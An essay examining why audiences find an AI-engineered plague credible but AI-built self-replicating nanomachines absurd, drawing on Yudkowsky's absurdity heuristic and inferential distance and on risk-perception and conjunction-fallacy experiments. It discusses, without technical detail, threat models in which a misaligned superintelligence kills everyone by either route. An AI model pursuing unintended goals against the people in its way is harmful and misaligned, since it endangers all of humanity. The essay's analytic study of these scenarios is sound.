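# The absurdity heuristic, inferential distance and belief in unfamiliar AI extinction scenarios

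## The absurdity heuristic, inferential distance and the question they raise

The absurdity heuristic and inferential distance are two ideas about why people reject claims that sound strange. The absurdity heuristic is the habit of judging a claim improbable because it does not resemble what one considers typical. Inferential distance is the number of concepts and steps of argument between what a listener already accepts and the claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, set out both ideas in two 2007 blog posts, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* and *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. People who worry about AI have since used them to explain why audiences dismiss some warnings.

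The warnings concern superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Suppose such a system were misaligned, pursuing goals its makers never intended, and people stood in its way. There are two common accounts of how it would kill everyone. In the first, the AI designs a disease or alters an existing one and arranges its release, causing a pandemic. In the second, it designs machines the size of bacteria that build copies of themselves out of air and sunlight, spread around the planet and strike everywhere at once. Both require the AI to outthink its opponents and to get physical work done in a laboratory. Yet many people who find the first account credible call the second science fiction.

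Some of them have written down why. One is leplen, who works in materials science and posted *For FAI* (2013), short for "friendly AI", on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. Leplen already believed that a smarter-than-human AI could take over the world by manipulating people, rigging elections and out-planning its enemies, but wrote that talk of nanomachines "sets off every crackpot alarm I have". If the jump from smart computers to nanobots had been leplen's first encounter with the field, leplen would have dismissed all of it as soft science fiction and been hard to persuade to take a second look. The reaction was partly technical, since leplen also had doubts about the energy needed to move single atoms and about how quickly the quantum calculations become unmanageable. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, describes the same reaction as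 common. It uses "sci-fi" to mean future inventions that may or may not work, which is milder than "impossible". The essay then sets aside advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and superhuman persuasion, and still finds plenty of danger in what remains.

Reviewers have also described the disease scenario as science fiction. An engineered virus is central to the fictional chapters of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, called those chapters a "sci-fi parable", and The Spectator's, *The end is nigh*, called them a "near-future sci-fi scenario". Both phrases partly describe the form, because the story is told as fiction. Still, the difference in how people receive the two scenarios looks like one of degree, and the question is why they are more dismissive of the nanomachines.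 Perhaps the nanomachines really are much less plausible, or perhaps they are just less familiar to people who have lived through a pandemic.

### Resemblance as a guide to probability

Yudkowsky built the absurdity heuristic on an older finding. In *Judgment under uncertainty*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) found that people judge how likely it is that A belongs to class B, or that process B will produce event A, mostly by how much A resembles B. They named this the representativeness heuristic. Their best-known illustration is Steve, a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail. When asked whether Steve is a farmer or a librarian, people say librarian because he fits the stereotype, and they ignore the fact that farmers far outnumber librarians.

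One of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows that people who judge by resemblance can ignore other relevant information. Subjects read short personality sketches of people supposedly picked at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the chance that each sketch described an engineer. Half the subjects were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half were told the reverse. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence. Both halves read the same sketches, so only their starting odds differed, 70 to 30 against 30 to 70, and the odds they gave should have differed by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44. They hardly differed. When a sketch of a man called Dick gave no useful information, subjects put the chance at 50% whichever group they had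 been told about. With no sketch to read, the same people correctly answered 70% or 30%, so they knew how to use the background numbers but stopped using them once they had a person to compare with a stereotype.

Yudkowsky described the absurdity heuristic as the reverse of the representativeness heuristic. The less a thing resembles what people expect from its supposed source, the less likely they think it is that the source produced it. His examples include an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing uphill, the dead coming back to life and machines thinking, though the last seems much less strange now than it did in 2007. He also suggested that the brain might have separate machinery for detecting absurdity. The post gives no evidence for this, and the idea may be unnecessary, since Tversky and Kahneman's definition of representativeness already included that people judge a connection between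 A and B improbable when A does not look like B.

A second guess in the post seems more useful. Yudkowsky suspected that absurdity provokes people more when it would ruin a plan or looks like cheating. Somebody who claims to have seen a little blue man in the street would seem merely odd, but he would provoke a stronger reaction if he asked for your wallet and promised that a little blue man would bring you a pot of gold in return. Yudkowsky had in mind projections of future technology, which in his experience draw an unusually violent "That's absurd!" A warning about AI usually comes with a request to stop building something or to pay for somebody's research. If the guess is right, such warnings should get the harsher response, and the disease story should get some of it too.

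The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) ties representativeness to questions about classes and processes. It ties the plausibility of a particular development to availability, or judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. An AI-made plague would seem plausible by both heuristics, because it resembles other plagues and everyone can recall one. Nanomachines would seem implausible by both. So a listener who says "absurd" may be reacting to poor resemblance, a shortage of examples, or something else, such as the familiarity and dread that researchers on risk perception have measured. Yudkowsky's post does not separate these.

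### When the heuristic becomes a bias

The absurdity heuristic can be a good rule of thumb. Most objects do not fall upward, so a person who doubts reports that one did will seldom be wrong. Helium balloons are an exception, and Yudkowsky asked when people could predict such exceptions. He called it absurdity bias when the heuristic overrides better evidence, or when people use it where surface resemblance is no guide, and he described three circumstances that produce this error.

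In the first case, someone knows the underlying laws. A person who understands why things fall, and can calculate that a helium balloon will rise, should rely on the calculation and disregard the observation that things generally fall. In practice, people find it hard to trust the calculation until they see the balloon go up. Yudkowsky's example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who was accused of fraud in 1913 for selling stock in a radio telephone company. He had said that a human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years, and his accusers called this "absurd."

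The second circumstance is broader, since the better evidence can be any abstract information that ought to outweigh appearances, such as a body of studies, and not only a law of physics. Yudkowsky's example is the claim that extra spending on medicine, at the margin, does no net good, which people reject because everybody knows that medicine cures. The example is awkward because a reader may doubt the claim after looking at the studies, without being biased. Yudkowsky himself allowed that people fail to take in abstract evidence for many reasons, and wanted to reserve the term for failures that begin with the sense of absurdity.

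The third circumstance, and the most important for forecasts, is when people extrapolate from surface features of a process that do not stay constant over the period in question. Yudkowsky thought this was true of the future over intervals of about fifty years. He added that over the last few centuries, "absurd" had been a less accurate forecast than "I don't know". Commenters immediately disputed this historical claim.

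For nanomachines, the first of these three tests would require a calculation that settles whether such machines can work, and specialists have disagreed about that for decades. The second would require evidence from outside physics, such as living cells or expert opinion. The third applies almost by assumption. If a superintelligence could do decades of research in a short time, a listener's sense of what laboratories produce in a normal year would no longer be a good guide.

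But the third circumstance removes a reason for disbelief without providing a reason for belief. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, noting that none of the twentieth century's surprises, so far as anyone knows, broke the law of conservation of energy. (A commenter pointed out that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists rescued the law by counting mass as energy.) Another commenter asked which aspects of the world keep their surface rules, and for how long. The post doesn't answer this question, which matters because chemical bonds will be as strong in fifty years as they are today, but what people can do with them may change a lot. A skeptic about nanomachines may be relying on the strength of the bonds or on what people can do with them today, and only the second kind of skepticism is open to the charge of bias.

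### Too many steps at once

Whereas the absurdity heuristic concerns how a conclusion looks, inferential distance is the number of steps a listener needs to reach it from what they already know. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Yudkowsky began with hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people, who had no writing and passed on all their knowledge by speech. He argued that all general knowledge in such a band is common knowledge. Someone who finds a new oasis has to tell the others where it is, but never has to explain what an oasis is or why one should drink water. No one needs to explain more than one new idea at a time. On this account, a band member who says something with no visible support is lying or stupid, and one who gets indignant when others do not believe it must be mad. Yudkowsky proposed that people still carry these expectations into a world of specialised disciplines,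 where a conclusion may be a hundred steps from anything the listener knows.

His example is a biologist defending evolution. The biologist can tell a physicist that evolution is the simplest explanation, and this carries great weight because physicists learn a history of their subject in which simple theories repeatedly succeed. Someone without that background finds the remark only mildly interesting. Simplicity doesn't help much with understanding office politics or fixing a car, so the listener doesn't see why the biologist treats it as decisive, and concludes that the biologist is arrogant and in love with a pet theory. The biologist, having given a reason that seems decisive and seen it rejected, concludes that nonscientists are idiots. Neither has noticed that the explanation needed to start two or three steps further back.

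The remedy in the post is to start from what the audience accepts and explain every step from there. This is hard because speakers sound crazy if they say anything they haven't yet supported, or if they rely on an argument more heavily than the audience thinks is justified. Mentioning that they are a dozen steps ahead comes across as condescending.

Yudkowsky's story about ancestral bands is a conjecture. He offered no evidence for it from anthropology or experiments, and the practical claim does not depend on it. He also mentioned two tendencies that could have the same effect in people of any ancestry: speakers overestimate how clear they are, and everyone models other minds as slightly altered copies of their own.

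The disease scenario requires a listener to accept fewer unfamiliar steps than the nanomachine scenario. Nearly everybody already accepts that diseases spread, that some of them kill, and that laboratories can alter them. The listener must also accept that an AI might arrange such a thing and that the result could leave no survivors, and the second of those is a bigger step than it looks. For the nanomachines, a listener must accept that cells are full of molecular machinery, that engineers could build comparable machinery to their own designs, that it could be tougher than anything living, that it could copy itself in the open, and that an AI could work all this out without decades of trial and error. An audience that hears only the conclusion of that argument is in the same position as the biologist's listener.

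Yudkowsky and Soares have tried to fill in the missing steps. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book, they admit that microscopic solar-powered factories which copy themselves may seem to "strain credulity", but reply that such things already exist. Algae are a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins from genetic instructions. This example shortens the inferential distance, but the machines in the scenario are supposed to do things that algae cannot, so the later steps still need their own arguments.

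Every step is also a place where the argument can fail. If a claim depends on five things, each with an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. Length alone is therefore a fair reason for lower credence (the probability a person gives to a claim), even for a listener who follows every step. Inferential distance can explain why a true claim sounds mad, but false claims sound mad for the same reason, because a crank is as many steps away from the audience as an expert is. A speaker who blames the distance for every disagreement lets no objection count against the claim.

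Speakers and listeners may also be judging different claims. In a note on the book's ending, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the technologies they name, including tiny molecular machines, are all "speculative, in a sense". They are more confident that a superintelligence would push technology close to its physical limits, and they offer the machines as a best guess at how that might look. But the audience hears a forecast about machines and judges that. Leplen objected that AI plus nanotechnology is less probable than AI alone, so the added detail makes the argument less credible and was unnecessary.

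The two ideas lead to somewhat different predictions. If people disbelieve a claim because of inferential distance, a patient explanation should change their minds. But if they disbelieve it because it sounds absurd, they may follow every step of the argument, find no fault, and still not believe the claim until they see it happen.

### When a quick dismissal is reasonable

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander once made fun of Neom, a Saudi development whose plans included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. A reader objected that he was simply using the absurdity heuristic, and that many people find some of his own beliefs absurd, including his belief in AI risk. Alexander replied in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* that every argument eventually relies on a judgement about what is absurd. If he showed that the building would cost ten times its budget,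 for example, he would be assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check this against their past projects, but then he would be assuming that they have no secret construction technology, and so on. Someone who never questions such assumptions is closed-minded, but nobody can investigate all of them.

Alexander had a workable rule for public argument, which was to stop at the first level where the people one is talking to agree. If they all think Neom is silly, pointing to it is enough. He objected to writers who claim to settle a live dispute and then just call the other side absurd. As a young man he had looked for rebuttals to a book of bad studies on extrasensory perception and found mostly jeering. By this rule, "that's science fiction" is a poor contribution to a debate about nanomachines, because the people in the debate disagree about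 whether nanomachines are science fiction.

Thinking alone is harder, because there is no opponent to say when to stop. Alexander accepted Yudkowsky's three circumstances but found them of limited use, because they cover only the rare occasions when somebody presents clear facts that contradict a first impression. They don't help a person who has only the first impression decide whether to look for facts. He offered what he called parts of a mediocre answer. One can make predictions and keep score. If the things one rates at 1% happen a third of the time, one is dismissing too early. One can also listen when a trusted person asks for a second look, and occasionally check something that seems beyond doubt.

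Alexander's last suggestion was to ask why anyone had made the claim at all. A random number between one and a million could be 282,058, but one can easily dismiss that guess because nobody had a reason to suggest it. Neom deserved more thought because a government was prepared to spend $500 billion on it, and anyone who calls the project absurd should explain why a government would do that. Alexander's explanation was that the king was a megalomaniac and his advisers were frightened. He did not much like explaining away a belief by its causes, and he said that such arguments always fail.

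Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) offers an account of that kind for AI. It lists the disasters people have expected from industrial technology, including nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and puts the fear of AI at the end. If people predict the end of civilization in every generation, one more prediction needs no special explanation. The record of past predictions deserves some weight, but less than it seems to, because no one would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction, and because the predictions about nuclear war and warming could still come true. The record also counts equally against the plague and the nanomachines, so it cannot explain why people accept one scenario and laugh at the other.

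### What it means for a reaction to track plausibility

People's sense that something is absurd is evidence that it is impossible if they react that way more often to impossible things than to possible ones. The evidence is stronger when the difference is larger.

If 20 of 100 proposed technologies are feasible, one should give each a 20% chance of being feasible before hearing any reaction to it. Suppose audiences call 95% of the infeasible ideas and 80% of the feasible ones absurd. The label then applies to 76 infeasible ideas and 16 feasible ones, so an idea called absurd has a 16 in 92 chance of being feasible, or about 17%. That is barely lower than the original 20%. If audiences instead call only 40% of the feasible ideas absurd, 8 of the 84 ideas with the label are feasible, and the estimate falls to about 10%.

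The table adds an audience that cannot tell the difference at all and another that is very good at telling it. The figures are invented, and the starting chance is 20% throughout.

| Infeasible ideas called absurd | Feasible ideas called absurd | Chance of feasibility after "absurd" | Chance of feasibility if nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 80% | 17% | 50% |
| 95% | 40% | 10% | 75% |
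| 95% | 4% | 1% | 83% |

The first audience calls nearly every idea absurd, and because most ideas are infeasible, it is right four times in five. Its complaints are still worthless as evidence, because it would make them whether or not an idea was feasible. Defenders of quick dismissal tend to cite how often it is right, which does not show that it can distinguish feasible ideas from infeasible ones.

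The bottom row is relevant to a confusion that a commenter found in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. "Absurd" can mean that a claim seems implausible on its surface, or that its probability is tiny, below 1% or 0.1%. The commenter thought that surface implausibility was surely some evidence against a claim, but that for predictions about the distant future it could never justify such a low probability on its own. The arithmetic supports this. Lowering a probability from 20% to 1% based on the reaction alone requires an audience that calls only about 4% of feasible ideas absurd. Someone who finds nanomachines outlandish and puts the chance at one in a thousand is either claiming that sort of discernment or relying on some other reason.

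There may be other reasons, and Leplen had some. When someone who works with materials for a living calls an idea absurd, that judgment is probably more reliable than a random audience's. The last column may overstate what an audience's acceptance shows. In the second row, the estimate rises from 20% to 50% when the audience doesn't object, because this audience so rarely accepts an infeasible idea. But if people accept anything that looks familiar, they will accept many infeasible ideas that resemble something in the news, and their acceptance of the plague story is then much weaker evidence than the table suggests.

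It is hard to find reliable figures on how well mockery predicts that an idea is infeasible. Enthusiasts like to list mocked ideas that later worked, but the calculation also requires feasible ideas that nobody mocked, infeasible ideas that people mocked, and infeasible ideas that everybody believed. A commenter made this objection to Yudkowsky's examples, calling them "a highly self-selected sample".

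## Experiments on familiarity, dread and ease of imagining

Psychologists have studied reactions to unfamiliar hazards since the 1970s, when the nuclear industry was struggling to understand why the public feared its power stations so much. Their experiments measured factors such as how new a danger is, how much people dread it and how easily they can picture it. A listener who finds a story about nanomachines absurd might be reacting to any of these, though the experiments did not concern nanomachines. The results are mixed. Some suggest that an unfamiliar danger looks worse than a familiar one, which is hard to reconcile with people laughing at it.

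### Thirty hazards on nine scales

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough*, questioned 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, power mowers, handguns, surgery and nuclear power. Some participants compared the items by risk of death and others by benefit to society. Everyone then rated each item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether it kills immediately or after a delay, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, and whether skill or care can prevent harm. They also covered whether the risk is new, whether it kills many people at once, whether people feel a gut-level dread of it, and whether a mishap would probably be fatal.

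Many of the ratings overlapped; hazards rated as new, for example, were usually also rated as poorly understood. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many measures to a few, and found that two factors were enough. Later studies called them dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is high for hazards that people see as catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and involuntary. Unknown risk is high for hazards that people see as new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood by science. The two factors were not clearly separated in 1978, when ratings of dread correlated about equally with both.

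Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with the same 30 items, nearly the same wording and 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. This time the division was cleaner. The table gives their loadings, which run from −1 to 1 and show how closely a scale's ratings follow each factor.

| How people rated the hazard | Unknown risk | Dread risk |
|---|---|---|
| Not understood by those exposed | 0.98 | 0.03 |
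| New | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Not understood by science | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Delayed | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Involuntary | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Dreaded | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Catastrophic | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Fatal | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The two factors captured 84% of the variation in the ratings. The ranking of the 30 items by perceived risk had also barely changed in 35 years, with a correlation of 0.83 between the old and new rankings. Both samples were small, so comparisons of single hazards between the two dates are rough, but the general pattern has held up well.

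### Nuclear power and DNA technology

Nuclear power was near the extreme on both factors in 1978. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) reports that League members ranked it the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while a panel of experts ranked it twentieth.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, described the beliefs behind this gap. Opponents of nuclear power thought a serious accident was likely within their lifetimes and imagined hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. The industry thought a major accident extremely unlikely and expected several layers of safety systems to limit the damage. The researchers suspected that people associated the power stations with nuclear weapons. Fear of radiation does not explain the difference, because people did not dread diagnostic X-rays and often underestimated their risks. Slovic and colleagues did not call the public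 irrational, because nobody could observe how often such rare accidents happen, specialists disagreed about the calculations, and experts had been wrong before, as when they let people watch atomic bomb tests from close range.

Slovic's 1987 paper also maps 81 hazards on the two factors. DNA technology is high on unknown risk and somewhat above the middle on dread, so its unfamiliarity had not led people to dismiss it. Slovic and colleagues had already described how the alarm began. Scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, had themselves pointed out a remote chance that new organisms would escape and cause contamination. The public first praised them for their sense of responsibility. Then the debate intensified, the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Leaders in the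 field soon regretted raising the matter.

This episode suggests that people don't dismiss dangers simply because they are new. Like the nanomachines, the feared organisms were microscopic, artificial and able to copy themselves, and no one had seen either do any harm. But the organisms were germs, and everybody already knew that germs could spread and kill.

### Whether newness makes a hazard seem worse

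The usual summary of this research is that people overestimate hazards that are new and dreaded. If novelty and dread were enough, nanomachines should terrify people, because they would be new and about as catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and involuntary as a hazard can be.

There is good evidence that people see dreaded hazards as riskier, but poor evidence that they see new hazards that way. In the 1978 data, perceived risk correlated 0.64 with dread and only 0.05 with newness. In the 2013 data, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that perceived risk rose by 4.4 points with each one-unit rise on the dread factor and fell by 4.5 points with each one-unit rise on the unknown factor. The average hazard scored about 35. The hazards people rated riskiest included handguns, smoking and firefighting, whose dangers are well known. Nuclear power had fallen to tenth place on unknown risk but was still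 second for perceived risk, so people had got used to it without coming to think it safe.

A different analysis of the same answers does show an effect of newness. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine scales separately, a one-point move toward "new" went with a 14.4-point increase in perceived risk. A one-point move toward "not understood by those exposed" went with a 17.3-point decrease, even though the two scales order the hazards in much the same way. Because the nine scales overlap and there are only 30 hazards, each of these estimates is weak evidence on its own. Newness may matter, but these studies do not settle whether it raises or lowers perceived risk.

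A more basic reason they can't explain the reaction to nanomachines is that all 30 items on the list exist. No participant doubted that motorcycles or pesticides were real or could kill people, so they were judging only how dangerous each item was. People who call nanomachines science fiction doubt that such machines can exist, and so object before considering how dangerous they would be. Dread also can't explain why people react differently to the two AI stories, since a plague that killed everyone would be just as dreadful as a swarm of machines that did so.

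### Causes of death and the limits of experience

Judgements of likelihood are more relevant to belief in extinction scenarios. In 1978 experiments summarised by Slovic and colleagues, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues told students and members of the League of Women Voters that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the annual deaths from 40 other causes. People generally knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They judged accidents about as deadly as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many people. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many.

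The researchers attributed many of these errors to availability. People overestimated dramatic causes of death and underestimated undramatic ones that kill one person at a time. A follow-up study counted reports of deaths in two newspapers on opposite coasts. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases. With true death rates held constant, people's estimates correlated at 0.89 and 0.85 with the number of deaths each paper reported. Slovic and colleagues did not conclude that newspapers caused the errors, since editors may print what their readers already think important.

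The numbers people give depend heavily on how a question is asked. When Lichtenstein and colleagues told another group about the 1,000 annual deaths from electrocution instead of the 50,000 on the roads, most estimates fell, some by a factor of five. In a separate experiment, people who estimated the death rate from influenza directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and asked to estimate the number of deaths, and their answers worked out at 6 per 100,000. Since the form of the question can change the answer more than 60-fold for influenza, polls that ask for the probability of extinction should be read with some care.

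Availability is more relevant to the two AI stories when nobody has any examples to recall. Robert Kates, a geographer who studied people living on flood plains in the early 1960s, called them "prisoners of their experience". They treated the worst recent flood as the upper limit and had trouble imagining one that had never happened. Yudkowsky (2006) applied this to extinction in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, a chapter for the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that a run of small disasters does not lead people to expect a large one, because they treat the small ones as the limit. Since humanity has never gone extinct, people may underestimate every risk of extinction.

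That argument also weakens the plague scenario. People can remember a pandemic, but every pandemic they remember or have read about left most of humanity alive. If experience limits what they find believable, they should accept that an AI could start a terrible outbreak but doubt that it would kill everyone. The plague story may seem credible partly because some listeners picture a worse version of the last pandemic. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, made a similar point in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). He wrote that it is probably easier to worry people about a pandemic that kills millions than about one that kills thousands, but that a pandemic that would kill billions may be the hardest of all.

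### What happens when people try to imagine it

Several experiments have tested whether people think an event is more likely after imagining it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked undergraduates to imagine the outcome of the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought his victory more likely. Carroll's first experiment had 97 participants. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory and colleagues, people who imagined being arrested for a crime, or winning a contest, came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

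The events in those studies were easy to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, tested what happens when an event is hard to picture. Students read about a disease whose symptoms were either easy to picture, such as muscle aches, or hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Those who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it. The second group seem to have treated the difficulty of imagining the symptoms as evidence about the disease.

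Of these experiments, this one comes closest to explaining the reaction to nanomachines. It suggests that asking a skeptical audience to imagine the scenario could backfire, because people who try and fail may then think it less likely. Imagining a plague would have the opposite effect, since everyone can picture a fever and a crowded hospital. But the students were judging their own chance of catching a disease they believed was real, which is quite different from judging whether a machine is physically possible.

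It is also unclear that nanomachines are hard to imagine, since films and novels have often depicted swarms of them. It is harder to imagine how an AI in a data centre would produce a swarm, and few people could describe even one step. Someone could therefore picture the outcome vividly but have no idea of the mechanism. The studies on imagining do not separate the two, because people can picture an election win or a headache without knowing any engineering.

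More recent work also suggests that the effect of imagining depends on who does it. The MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* lists two studies from the COVID-19 pandemic. In one, pairing facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of the risk. In the other, imagining a personalised scenario increased the perceived risk of transmission only among older adults. Both studies concerned a virus that was already circulating, so they extend the earlier findings to familiar dangers but provide little evidence about strange ones.

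### Hard names and harmful additives

Processing fluency is how easily people can take in a statement, name or image. To test whether it affects judgements of danger, Song and Schwarz (2009), in *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, had students rate the harmfulness of invented food additives with twelve-letter names. Magnalroxate was among the easiest to pronounce and Hnegripitrom among the hardest, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *If It's Hard to Say, It Must be Risky*. The students rated additives with difficult names as more harmful. They also thought those additives were newer, and this impression of novelty accounted for the effect on perceived harm in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable.

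In a third study, Song and Schwarz asked students about amusement-park rides. The students expected rides with hard names to be more likely to make them sick, but also more exciting and adventurous. So the hard names made the rides seem riskier in both the bad sense and the good one, rather than simply making them seem worse.

Later work has weakened this finding. In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky* (2017), Štěpán Bahník and Marek Vranka concluded that the result depended on the particular names used. When they constructed new sets of names, the hard ones were not reliably judged more harmful, and in the one study where they were, the hard names could also be longer than the easy ones. The original result may still hold for the original names, but it is weak evidence that unfamiliar words generally sound dangerous.

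Taken at face value, the experiment implies that "diamondoid mechanosynthesis" should frighten people more than "flu". But it had the same limitation as the list of 30 hazards, because the researchers presented the additives as real substances and gave participants no chance to dismiss Hnegripitrom as science fiction.

### Details that make a story more or less convincing

Both AI stories add a particular method of killing to the general claim that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. Adding such details can never make a claim more probable, as leplen's objection to the nanomachines implied. Yet people often rate a detailed story as more probable than a less detailed version of it, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

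Yudkowsky's chapter collects several demonstrations by Tversky and Kahneman. The most famous concerns Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who as a student had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 88 undergraduates, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". In another experiment, 125 students bet on the rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, with $25 to win if their chosen sequence came up. About 65% chose a sequence that contained a shorter one on offer, even though the shorter one was certain to win at least as often. They chose the longer sequence because its extra green roll made it look more typical of the die.

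Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a conference in the early 1980s, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman similarly found that students thought a flood that drowns more than a thousand people was likelier when they were told it was caused by a Californian earthquake. They also found that the effect shrinks when people count cases instead of judging probabilities, but questions about AI are rarely in that form.

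People make a related error when they divide an event into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed students a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, and asked what share of failures each accounted for. With the full diagram, students assigned 7.8% to "all other problems". The researchers then removed three branches for another group. Since the first group had assigned 39% of failures to those branches, the "other" category should have risen to 46.8%, but it only about doubled. Mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly. When the researchers split one branch into two, people assigned the two together about 30% more failures than the single branch.

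In the 1990s Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler developed support theory, a general account of such results. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can judge the same event more likely under one description than another. Unpacking a description into named possibilities usually raises its judged probability because it reminds people of things they had overlooked. In later experiments, unpacking could also lower the judged probability when the named possibilities were atypical ones that people found unconvincing.

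That exception may matter a good deal for claims about AI extinction. If a speaker says that an AI could kill everyone "by nanomachines or in some other way", listeners may judge the entire claim by that untypical example. An engineered pandemic would be a more typical example, because it sounds like a normal way for many people to die. The conjunction experiments fit this pattern, since extra details made a claim seem more likely when they resembled what people expected of Linda, the die or the Soviet Union. Nanomachines don't resemble anything that most people expect of a computer program.

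This reaction would be a mistake as a judgement about AI. If a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence could kill everyone, and then hears of a route that seems to have only a one in a thousand chance of working, the 10% should not fall, because it already included every other route. But if the 10% rested partly on trust in the speaker, the listener has a good reason to lower it somewhat, because a speaker who chooses a poor example may have poor judgement.

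### Two judgements about one hazard

The findings are easier to reconcile if people judge separately how likely an unfamiliar hazard is to be real and how bad it would be if it were. Unfamiliarity may make a hazard seem less likely but worse. For example, a strange additive that is definitely in the food seems worse than an ordinary one, while a strange machine that may not be possible seems less likely than a disease.

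This would explain why results from the 30 hazards and the additives do not carry over to extinction. Those studies took the hazards as real, so people judged only their severity. Everyone dies in both AI stories, so the severity is the same and the difference in reaction has to come from how believable each story is to the listener. To use invented figures, a listener might give the plague a 20% chance of being possible and the nanomachines 1%. Even if the machines seem three times as horrible, chance multiplied by horror is still almost seven times greater for the plague.

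Sherman and colleagues' experiment and Kates's work on floods support this reading's claim about credence. Its claim about severity depends on Song and Schwarz's result, which has not replicated well with new names, and on the risk-perception studies, whose findings are clear on dread but mixed on newness. The alarm over recombinant DNA is evidence against the reading unless one adds that people already believed in germs. None of these experiments asked the same people both questions about the same unfamiliar hazard, so the two-judgement reading is an inference across studies designed for other purposes.

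Researchers could easily test this directly by writing two descriptions of an invented hazard that differ only in how familiar the mechanism sounds, then asking participants how likely the hazard is and, separately, how much harm it would do if it happened. Participants should rate the unfamiliar version as less likely but more harmful. A hazard that kills a few thousand people would work better than one that causes extinction, because participants could not rate one version of extinction as much worse than another.

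Sandman's description of how people handle unlikely disasters is close to this reading, although it comes mostly from forty years of consulting. He thinks people find it hard to remember that something is both awful and unlikely, so they focus on one and neglect the other. They exaggerate many unlikely disasters, but past some point they "round off 'extremely unlikely' to 'impossible'". He also describes a seesaw effect in listeners who are torn. If a speaker stresses how terrible a disaster would be, they reply that it is too unlikely to worry about, and if the speaker stresses how unlikely it is, they reply that it is too terrible to ignore. On that view, a vivid account of nanomachines killing everyone at once invites the reply that it is far-fetched.

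The rounding is often unjustified. In a follow-up to the study on causes of death, people chose which of two causes was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, and at a million to one or more they were right 90% of the time. Yudkowsky suggested, as a rough conversion, treating an expert's "million to one" as perhaps twenty to one when no solid data or well-tested model supports it. The study's figures are for ordinary causes of death and do not transfer directly to nanomachines, but they are a reason to distrust anyone's feeling that something is impossible.

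### Other explanations, and a warning about all of them

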